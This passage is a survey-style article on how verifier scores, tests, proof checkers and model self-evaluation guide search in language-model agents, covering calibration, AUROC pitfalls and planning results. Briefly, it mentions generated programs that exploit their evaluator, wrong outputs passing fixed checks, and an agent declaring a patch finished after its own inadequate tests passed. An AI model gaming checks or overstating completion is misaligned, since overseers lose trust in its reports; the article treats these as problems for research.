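# Verifier signals and model self-evaluation as guides for search in language-model agents

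## How language-model agents search and where scores enter

A language-model agent is a program that puts a large language model in a loop with an environment. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input before the next action. Such agents repair software, operate websites and look for new algorithms. Because a language model samples its output partly at random, the same agent can make many different attempts at one task, and some succeed where others fail. Search means generating several attempts, or several continuations of one attempt, and keeping the best. It helps only if something can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Researchers call anything in that role a verifier. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model trained to grade, or the agent's own model prompted to rate its work, which is called self-evaluation. Researchers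 disagree about how well each can guide a search.

Suppose an agent receives a bug report for the web framework Django and a copy of the code repository. It looks for the relevant files, plans, edits, runs tests and eventually submits a patch. The full record of the attempt, including the model's reasoning, its commands and their output, is called a trajectory. Now suppose the agent has found the right file and could plausibly edit either of two functions. If it can restore the repository to its state before the edit, it can try both, and each continuation is called a branch.

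In *SWE-Search*, Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024) built such an agent on five models, including GPT-4o, and stored the repository's states in a commit tree so that the agent could return to any earlier one. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real GitHub issues. A patch counts as a success if it passes hidden tests that fail before the correct fix and pass after it. The agent can run the repository's existing tests and write new ones, but it never sees the hidden tests, so every score used during the search is a proxy for whether the patch will pass them.

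An agent can use a score to decide which branch to extend next, which to drop, when to stop, and which patch to submit. Choosing a patch to submit only requires scores that rank the finished candidates correctly, but a rule such as "stop once a patch scores 0.9" requires that a score of 0.9 reliably indicate a good enough patch.

### Five ways to search

In best-of-N, the simplest procedure, the agent makes N complete attempts independently, and a verifier scores each one. The scores are used only at the end, when the system submits the highest-scoring attempt. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues, and used a trained verifier to choose one. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Best-of-N's success rate cannot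 exceed coverage, the chance that at least one of the N attempts is correct. A verifier that accepts some wrong patches lowers this limit further, to the precision ceiling.

Iterative correction works on one attempt at a time. The agent drafts a patch, runs a check, reads the output and revises, until the check passes or the budget runs out. It uses the score to decide when to stop and the error message to guide the next edit. Many systems combine this with parallel sampling. In *CodeMonkeys* (2025), a model revises an edit together with a test for that edit. The system runs several of these loops in parallel to produce ten edit-test pairs per issue, then selects from them. Coverage on SWE-bench Verified reached 69.8%, which is the share of issues with at least one correct edit among the candidates, whether or not the system selects it.

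Both procedures score finished drafts. Best-first search scores unfinished work. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, gave a version for web agents that carries over to the Django bug if one reads "state" as a version of the repository plus the history that led to it. The system keeps a frontier, a priority queue of states it has reached but not yet evaluated, and repeats the following steps:

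1. Take the state with the highest priority from the frontier.
2. Compute its value, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to lead to success. Koh and colleagues obtained it by prompting a multimodal model with the task and the screenshots so far.
3. If this is the highest value yet, record the state as the best one.
4. If the value reaches a threshold θ, or the number of evaluated states reaches the budget c, stop and return to the best state.
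5. Otherwise, unless the branch has reached the maximum depth d, have the agent's model propose b next actions, execute each, and put the resulting states on the frontier.

If the next state in the queue is on another branch, the agent backtracks to reach it. The agent uses the score to decide which state to extend, when to stop and what to return. It drops a branch only implicitly, by leaving it in the queue until the budget runs out. New states enter the frontier with their parent's value, because scoring each one immediately would have required more backtracking in the simulator. Sibling actions therefore start with equal scores. With d = 5, b = 5 and c = 20, Koh and colleagues raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%.

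Best-first search follows its current estimates, so one wrongly low value can bury a good branch. Monte Carlo tree search adds a reason to revisit neglected branches. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe its four phases. Selection walks down the tree from the root, choosing an action at each node. Expansion adds new nodes, which the language model samples. Simulation plays onward from a new node to estimate its eventual reward. Backpropagation carries that estimate up the path and updates the statistics of every node on it. At each node, selection takes the action a with the largest value of

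UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where s is the current node, Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of taking action a there, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken a from it, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The name stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Say the search has visited the node before the Django edit ten times. It tried the edit to function A eight times, with an average value of 0.6, and the edit to function B twice, with 0.4. With c = 1 the formula gives A about 1.14 and B about 1.47, so the search tries B again. With c = 0.2 the figures are 0.71 and 0.61, and it stays with A.

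Antoniades and colleagues modified this rule by adding a bonus for shallow nodes and a penalty for deep ones, αe^(−β(d−1)) − γ√d, where d is the node's depth and α, β and γ are constants. A prompted model read the whole trajectory so far and produced the value, along with an explanation that the agent received when it tried again from the parent node. In one case, the agent edited the code, ran tests it had chosen, which passed, and reported that it was finished. The value model returned a low score because the tests missed some cases. On the second try, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then fixed the patch. The search also dropped nodes after consecutive low scores.

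The agent used a separate step to choose which patch to submit, a debate among several model instances over up to five candidates. When the search had produced a correct patch, the agent picked it 84% of the time using the debate and 73% of the time using the value score. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 25.7% without search to 31.0% with it, and would have been 34.0% if a task counted as solved when any of five submissions was correct. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026 and the percentages are out of date, but the design is still the clearest example of one agent using scores for all four decisions.

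Evolutionary search keeps a population of complete candidates instead of a tree. It is better suited to tasks where the score is itself the goal, such as making a function faster, than to tasks with a pass-or-fail result, such as fixing a bug. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented the best-known system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Its developer, Google DeepMind (2025), describes a loop in which a prompt sampler assembles material for the language models, the models write new programs, evaluators score them, and a database stores the results for later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as deterministic code that runs a program and returns a number, such as the density of a sphere packing. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a version of the loop for code repositories, which samples a parent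 branch from the database, has a coding agent improve it in an isolated copy, evaluates the result, has a second agent reject programs that exploit the evaluator, and stores what remains. A run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The score affects which programs become parents and which one is returned at the end, so an error in the score can propagate through many generations.

### Where the score comes from

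Possible sources of scores differ in how independent they are of the model whose work they score. One practical test of independence is whether the model's misreading of the bug report would carry over into the score.

A formal proof checker is the most independent of the model. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, whatever produced the proof, and leaves open only whether the formal statement captures what the user wanted. Next are tests that people supplied with the task. These don't depend on the model either, but they can be incomplete or check the wrong thing. Shum and colleagues point out that tests from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. When the model writes the tests, running them still shows how the code behaves, but the expected results come from the same reading of the report as the patch, so one mistake can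 enter both.

A trained verifier scores a trajectory by reading it, without running anything. Shum and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer YES or NO to whether a trajectory resolved its issue, using test outcomes as training labels. If l_y and l_n are the log probabilities the model gives to YES and NO, the score is exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n)), a number between 0 and 1. Because the labels come from running tests, flaws in the tests carry over into the score. The verifier is also not fully independent of the agents it grades in the best-of-32 experiment, since they all belong to the Qwen3 family.

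Without such training, another model's judgement is not grounded in execution unless the trajectory shows test results. When a model judges its own output, the score does not even come from a separate model. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to extract this self-judgement. One method prompts the model to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Another, known as P(True), asks for a 0 or 1 and uses the probability of the 1. A third asks no question and uses the length-adjusted probability that the model gave its answer while writing it.

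That last method is close to the least independent source, the model's internal states. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, studied token-level certainty, which summarises how sharply the model's predictions concentrate on a few possible next tokens. Other researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the network's activations.

A score from a source independent of the model can still be wrong, as when a supplied test suite misses part of a bug, and a model's rating of its own work may be right. Systems also combine sources. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a score for individual steps and a score for the outcome.

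### How to measure a score

A verifier that accepts or rejects candidates has a true positive rate, the share of correct candidates it accepts, and a false positive rate, the share of wrong candidates it accepts. Both are needed to judge a verifier, because one that accepts everything has a perfect true positive rate. *SWE-Critix* (2026) reports a case close to this, in which an untrained Qwen3 model given more than 43,000 coding trajectories recognised almost none of the failed ones as failures. After training, it recognised 64% of them, which leaves a false positive rate of 36%.

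When a verifier returns a number, both rates depend on the chosen threshold. In the following invented example, two verifiers sort thirty attempts at the Django bug, half of them correct, into the same three groups.

| Attempts in group | Correct | Wrong | Score from verifier A | Score from verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

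With a threshold of 0.5, verifier A accepts 14 of the 15 correct attempts (93%) and 6 of the 15 wrong ones (40%). Verifier B accepts all 30 attempts, so both of its acceptance rates are 100%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table contains 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs. The correct attempt scores higher in 171 and ties in 43, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Both verifiers have the same AUROC because they rank the attempts in the same order.

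The two verifiers differ in calibration. When a verifier is calibrated, nine in ten of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups attempts into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and actual success rate across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen equal bins and adds the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower is better for both measures. Verifier A has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.14, while Verifier B has 0.45 and 0.43. They would work equally well for best-of-N. But if an agent stops once a patch scores 0.9, nine in ten of the patches it stops on with A are correct, while with B it stops on the first patch,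 which is correct half the time.

Real verifiers can also become much less calibrated while ranking candidates almost as well. Shum and colleagues varied the mix of successes and failures in their training data. With two successes per failure, the verifier reached an AUROC of 0.805 and a calibration error of 0.080 on Qwen3-Coder-Flash trajectories. With eight failures per success, AUROC fell only to 0.778, but calibration error rose to 0.349. Best-of-32 success was similar, at 62.0% and 60.2%. Verifiers with similar best-of-N gains can also have different AUROCs, because best-of-N depends only on which candidate ranks first. Two of their early verifiers improved best-of-N by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUROCs differed by 0.095. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) likewise found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying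 correct answers.

Bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ranking. With some labelled attempts, one can rescale the scores to correct their calibration, but this leaves their order unchanged, so it can't improve a bad ranking.

### Ranking attempts and ranking tasks

Shum and colleagues computed AUROC over a pool of 32 attempts at each of 500 issues. Pooling is common practice, but it can give a high AUROC to a score that only tracks how hard each issue is. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two real Django issues that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose every attempt at the easier issue gets a high score and every attempt at the harder one gets a low score, regardless of the trajectory. Of the 100 pairs of one success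 and one failure, 81 match an easy-issue success with a hard-issue failure, and the score orders them correctly. It orders one pair incorrectly, the hard-issue success and the easy-issue failure. The remaining 18 pairs compare attempts at the same issue and are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, even though the AUROC within each issue is 0.5.

In general,

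A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

where A_within is the AUROC over pairs from the same task, A_cross is the AUROC over pairs from different tasks, and w is the fraction of pairs that share a task. In the Django example w is 0.18. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks it nearly vanishes: Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93% of pairs in two collections of coding runs crossed tasks. If an experiment has only one attempt per problem, w is zero, and as Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out, no pooled AUROC from it, however high, can by itself show that a predictor picked up anything about the attempt.

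The gap is also large in measured scores. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that, on about 80,000 runs of three Llama-3 models, a predictor using only the failure rate of other runs at the same task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A predictor using the first five turns of the trajectory reached 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within tasks, and the within-task figure rose to 0.653 after twenty turns. On runs of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task figure stayed at chance for the first twenty turns. For token-level certainty on mathematics and science questions, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.799 pooled and 0.583 among answers to the same question. The same-question signal was weak but above chance, and it was stronger near the end of an answer.

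Comparing runs on the same task is still not enough if different models produced them. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tested trajectory predictors on seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, with one run per model on each issue. The predictors scored about 0.60 within issues, but only 0.42, below chance, when the weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed. The predictions largely reflected which model had produced the run, which doesn't help in most searches because all branches come from the same model.

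Trajectory length can mislead a search. Across an agent's runs on many tasks, failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, because hard tasks produce long runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents and found that when different agents attempted the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer. A search that dropped long branches because of the pattern across tasks could be dropping the wrong ones.

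A well-calibrated score can also fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and that scores every easy answer 0.95 and every hard one 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among answers to one question, because those answers all get the same score. In their experiments on nine open models from 2024, a bare yes-or-no self-rating had the lowest calibration error after rescaling, 0.005, but ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. P(True) had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly. When they used the scores to weight a vote over ten answers, P(True) needed 46% fewer samples than an unweighted vote with the same accuracy, and the yes-or-no rating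 needed 10% fewer.

Search needs the within-task ranking because its branches all belong to one task. If every candidate patch for the Django bug gets the same score, best-of-N submits one at random and succeeds no more often than a single attempt. In Monte Carlo tree search, equal values leave only the exploration term, which spreads visits evenly over good and bad branches. A score that reflects only task difficulty can help decide which bugs deserve more computation, but it cannot justify abandoning a particular run. In replays of recorded runs under a fixed token budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

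## The case for executable tests and external checkers

Many researchers respond to weak scores of this kind by relying on them as little as possible. They want the model to propose candidates and external software to decide when one is good enough. A search submits whatever its final check accepts, so a poor check wastes good candidates. Running a program or checking a proof also produces information that the model did not have when it wrote the candidate, whereas a model that rereads its work may only repeat the misreading that caused the error.

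Some direct evidence of such repeated misreadings comes from *Verification Mirage* (2026), which had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of the other models, even after statistical adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how often each model's wrong answers were accepted. The experiment used single questions rather than agent tasks, but it measures the dependence between a model's errors and its judgments of them that worries advocates of external checks.

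### The argument from planning

The fullest statement of the view comes from a group at Arizona State University that works on automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models can neither produce plans reliably nor verify them. In their tests, GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. It solved 4% in Mystery Blocksworld, a version with disguised names, which do not affect a conventional planning program.

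Kambhampati and colleagues mainly disputed the assumption that a model which cannot solve a problem might still recognise a solution. In complexity theory, checking an answer is often far easier than finding one, but they argued that this applies to algorithms that work the problem through. If a model instead retrieves something similar to its training data, the computational difficulty of the task has little to do with its performance, and there is no reason to expect it to check answers better than it finds them. They allowed one exception, for models trained on corrections as well as on correct answers.

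In a proposed loop called LLM-Modulo, the model suggests a plan and a bank of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, for instance whether each action is possible when its turn comes or whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The system returns a plan only once every hard critic accepts it, so any plan it returns is correct as far as the hard critics can test, however unreliable the model. The loop may still fail to find a plan, because the model may never suggest one that passes.

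For formal planning problems, the hard critic was VAL, a program that checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the final state meets the goal. With VAL checking the plans, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld because the model rarely suggested anything workable. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best earlier method with GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time. Critics raised that rate about sixfold in ten rounds, but most plans still failed.

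Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested which part of such a loop improves the results. They gave GPT-4 100 problems in each of four domains. In Game of 24 the model must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, and in graph colouring it must colour a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The loops ran for up to 15 rounds, and the external checker made no mistakes.

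| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | External checker, verdict only | External checker names first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts, external checker | Majority vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

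Self-checking lowered the success rate in three of four domains. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted very few wrong answers, but it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans. The loop therefore discarded correct answers and reached its round limit with worse ones. Self-checking helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 was a better judge, rejecting 15% of correct plans and accepting 19% of wrong ones.

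Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback matters little and that most of the gain comes from many guesses and a sound checker. Three of the domains fit that conclusion, but Blocksworld doesn't fit it well, since naming the first error raised success there from 60% to 87%. The external checker applied the same standard as the final grading, so the column for fresh attempts measures coverage over 15 tries.

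In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern outside planning. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When they used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. On the multiple-choice test CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round without the correct answers, but rose to 89.7% when the researchers used those answers to stop the loop.

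The gains with known answers are larger than a realistic check could produce. On a multiple-choice question, learning that an answer is wrong eliminates an option, and Stechly and colleagues note that even a very simple agent can then succeed by never repeating an answer. The losses without known answers are harder to dismiss, because Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts with GPT-4-Turbo and accuracy fell with each of them.

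### What later models changed

These experiments used GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and some of their conclusions no longer hold. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to Blocksworld with models from October 2024 in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, then criticised and revised it for up to ten rounds. On problems with three to five blocks, success rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when each verdict was a majority vote over five critiques, and reached 91.5% when VAL replaced the self-critique. On problems with up to seven blocks, a single self-critique per round raised success from 57.2% to 79.5%, compared with 92.7% using VAL.

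The prompt explains much of the difference from the earlier results. It contained the rules of the domain and instructions to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state. When Bohnet and colleagues removed these elements one after another, the final success rate fell from 79.5% to 57.5%. The first attempts had already reached 56.1%, so simply asking the model to check the plan still achieved almost nothing. The gain came from having the model carry out in text roughly the procedure that VAL runs. This is possible when someone has written down all the rules, but a Django bug report doesn't come with such a list. The model also mattered, since the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. The most common remaining error was accepting a wrong plan.

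Models also became much better at producing plans, so the claim that they cannot plan is out of date. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better than earlier models on a planning benchmark but was still far from solving all of it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) then tested newer models on 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and GPT-3.5 solved none, while the best of three conventional planners solved 234. When random strings replaced all the names in the tasks, Gemini still solved 231.

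A narrower argument for external checks still holds, which is that a model's plan comes with no guarantee. For this reason, Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed. The Arizona State group made the same point about o1 in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), where they placed the model in a loop with external verifiers. In some domains, a cheap model in such a loop could match or beat an expensive one. GPT-4o-mini, for example, reached 97% in up to 50 rounds, for $2.48 in total.

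Self-checking has improved as well. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued writing. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) showed that training small models to check solutions made them much more accurate at judging their own work. Kambhampati and colleagues had allowed for this exception. The part of their position that still stands is that a model's verdict, however accurate on average, can't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

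### Many attempts, with and without a checker

The value of a checker grows with the number of attempts, because more attempts bring in rarer successes that something must then find. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this by sampling up to 10,000 answers per problem. Coverage kept rising over the whole range, and for most tasks it roughly followed the curve

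coverage ≈ exp(a · k^b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the data, both negative when coverage rises with k. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. A curve of this form through those two points has b ≈ −0.21 and would reach 75% only after about 7,000 attempts.

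For tasks with an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. They had no such checker for choosing among answers to mathematical word problems, so they tried three common methods: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. On 128 problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

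Majority voting was bound to stop improving, since an answer that appears in 1% of samples will rarely win a vote. The reward model could in principle have found such answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that ended in the right answer, to check whether there was anything for a better verifier to detect, and found the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them. The result is therefore evidence against these particular selection methods from 2024, and leaves open whether a better model-based verifier would keep improving as coverage rises.

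The 56% coding result also needs a qualification, because the successful patches were identified with the hidden tests that define success, which an agent repairing a real bug would not have. The 56% is therefore coverage, and a developer who ran 250 attempts with weaker tests would solve fewer issues. The same qualification applies to the cost comparison, in which five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total and one Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt per issue solved 26.7% for $51.

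Even the benchmark's tests were not fully reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky test suites, which can pass and fail the same patch on different runs. In CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct, often because the tests allowed only one of several valid outputs. Tests also sometimes accept wrong outputs, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often.

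### Proof checkers

Formal proof comes closest to the ideal check. Lean is a programming language and proof checker for mathematics and software. When it accepts a complete proof, the search can stop, and the only remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the intended claim.

Lean helps much less with an unfinished proof. It reports errors and lists open goals, but it does not estimate which of two partial proofs is closer to completion. Counting open goals is a poor substitute, because a good step may split one hard goal into three easy ones. Search systems therefore need a second signal. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, notes that most use a numerical score for each partial proof, as in the tree searches for code and web agents. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that helped reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International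 Mathematical Olympiad, used a trained value function inside a tree search. BFS-Prover orders its queue by the probabilities that its proof-writing model assigns.

Yao replaced the numerical score with a language model's judgement. For each of 423 specifications of small programs, the agent had to write the code and a Lean proof that it met the specification. A parent agent read reports from subagents, chose what to extend and suggested a strategy. The subagents searched Lean's mathematical library and submitted proofs to the checker. A task counted as solved only if the checker accepted the proof. Yao compared two versions of this design with a single agent working in one continuous conversation, and allowed each 50 model calls per task.

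| Search with GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single agent, no branching | 95.0% |
| Tree over partial proofs | 67.8% |
| Tree over full working histories | 88.2% |

All three approaches had the same model, checker and call budget, so the 27-point gap comes from how the search was organised. In the tree over partial proofs, each new subagent received the current proof but not the library searches behind it, so it spent its turns repeating them. First-round subagents made 11.5 searches per submission, compared with 5.3 for the single agent in its first ten calls. Preserving the full history recovered most of the loss. On the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the improved tree led until each approach had used about 120,000 tokens per task, but the single agent finished at 87.1%, compared with 72.6% for the tree. Yao's explanation is that branching helps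 an agent find a workable strategy, but every decision by the parent risks interrupting a long effort that was about to succeed.

It is unclear how well the parent judged which attempts were promising. After a failed first round, subagents that the parent resumed solved the task 48.6% of the time, compared with 18.0% for subagents it sent in a new direction. Yao suggests that the parent tended to resume attempts that were already close to a solution. But the two groups contain different tasks, and the parent may have resumed more often on easy ones. In small trials, adding a sceptical reviewer model or having a model judge rank submissions made no difference beyond ordinary variation between runs.

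Yao's May 2026 survey of computer-checked mathematics covers other approaches. Some provers have dropped explicit tree search and rely on the model's own extended reasoning. Other systems, such as Numina-Lean-Agent, give a general coding agent access to Lean without further training. These systems are competitive with specialised provers on standard benchmarks. A checked proof looks the same whichever method found it, so a new theorem verified in Lean is evidence that the final check works, but not evidence of which signal guided the search.

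### Programs with a measurable score

Evolutionary program search has an advantage here, because its evaluator can guide the search as well as end it. Kambhampati and colleagues cite FunSearch, a 2023 predecessor of AlphaEvolve, as an example of the generate-and-test design they favour. Its fine-tuned model guessed solutions and an external evaluator tested them. FunSearch's developers considered the evaluator critical for rejecting plausible but flawed solutions.

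In AlphaEvolve, a program that packs spheres slightly better than its parent is already a better answer, whereas a failed proof has no comparable score. However, the evaluator measures only the current program, and a mediocre program may contain the idea that leads to the best result many generations later. AlphaEvolve also depends on its language models to propose useful changes, so the evaluator alone does not explain its successes. Those successes do show how much a search can achieve when scoring each candidate takes little compute and does not depend on the model's self-evaluation, provided the search does not exploit flaws in the evaluator.

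### Tasks without a checker

Advocates of executable tests and external checkers admit that these methods cover a limited range of tasks. Huang and colleagues observe that good external feedback is often unavailable, and that someone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask a model for them. Kambhampati and colleagues note that a checker for Game of 24 needs only simple arithmetic, but that verifiers for other problems can take substantial work, and that someone has to write any simulator used for checking.

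They propose building partial checks, and compare this to planning a NASA mission, where each human or automated reviewer can at best report no objection from its own point of view. In the travel-planning study, the language model helped list the critics the task needed and wrote working code for several of them. This makes checks easier to obtain but less independent of the model. The guarantee is also weaker, since a plan that passes every critic may still fail on something none of them examines.

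Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal problems into a language such as Lean, so that an exact checker can verify solutions. That may suit mathematics but offers little for creative writing, where, they note, comparing samples is partly subjective. For such tasks they suggest using models that can assess their own outputs, which would extend repeated sampling to far more kinds of work.

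## The case for letting the model score its own work

Supporters' first argument for self-evaluation is that many tasks have no external checker. A request for an essay or an obscure fact on the web doesn't come with a test suite, and even a good suite can't grade a half-written patch. The model doing the work can produce a score in all of these cases at every step.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Tree of Thoughts* that a model's score of its own work only needs to be accurate enough to help choose where to search next. They presented self-evaluation as a third kind of search heuristic, alongside rules written by programmers, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, and judgment learned through training, as in the Go program AlphaGo. A language model can instead evaluate a position by reasoning about it in words, which is more flexible than fixed rules and needs no extra training.

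### Judging can be easier than producing

The central argument is that recognising a good answer often takes less work than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that this helps a language model, because a model that recalls similar cases instead of working through the problem doesn't benefit from the check being easier. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested the argument on deep web search, where the model has to work through the check with a search tool.

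Their main benchmark, BrowseComp, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. In one, the agent must identify a 1992 video game using clues about its series, such as that the fifth game was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent may need dozens of searches to find a candidate, but can then check each clue fairly quickly. Zeng and colleagues turned their search agents into verifiers by changing the instructions. The verifier received a proposed answer, used the same search tool to check it against the question's conditions, and reported its confidence. The table gives the average number of tool calls for searching and for verifying. GAIA is a benchmark of general assistant tasks.

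| Model | BrowseComp, solving | BrowseComp, checking | GAIA, solving | GAIA, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Checking took much less work than solving on BrowseComp, but with K2 on GAIA it took almost as much. Zeng and colleagues used no verifier on another search benchmark because solving and checking were about equally hard. They also point out that checking can be the harder task for some problems. For example, showing that a program has no security holes can be much harder than writing it.

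They then compared two ways to spend extra computation. With eight GLM-4.5 attempts at each of 100 BrowseComp questions, a majority vote was right 35.7% of the time. Raising the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls and brought accuracy to 40.8%. Keeping the eight attempts and adding the verifier took about 100 more calls and brought it to 45%. That figure comes from a weighted vote, in which each answer y receives

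score(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ · 1[yᵢ = y]

where yᵢ is the answer from attempt i, cᵢ is the verifier's confidence in it, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. For K2, the verifier raised accuracy from about 10% to 18% for 77 extra calls, while more attempts reached only 15.2% for about 370.

This is good evidence for the argument about how much work checking takes, though the setting was favourable. Besides rereading the answer, the verifier looked up pages that the original attempt may not have found, which gave it a chance to notice a mistake. Although Tongyi DeepResearch was built for long web searches, it did so poorly as a verifier that Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 judge its answers instead. Its rise from 43% to 69% on BrowseComp therefore didn't come from self-scoring.

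Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, give the argument a mathematical form. They compare one answer sampled from a model with the answer that the same model selects from N of its own samples. For n questions, they measure the model's uncertainty about each kind of answer:

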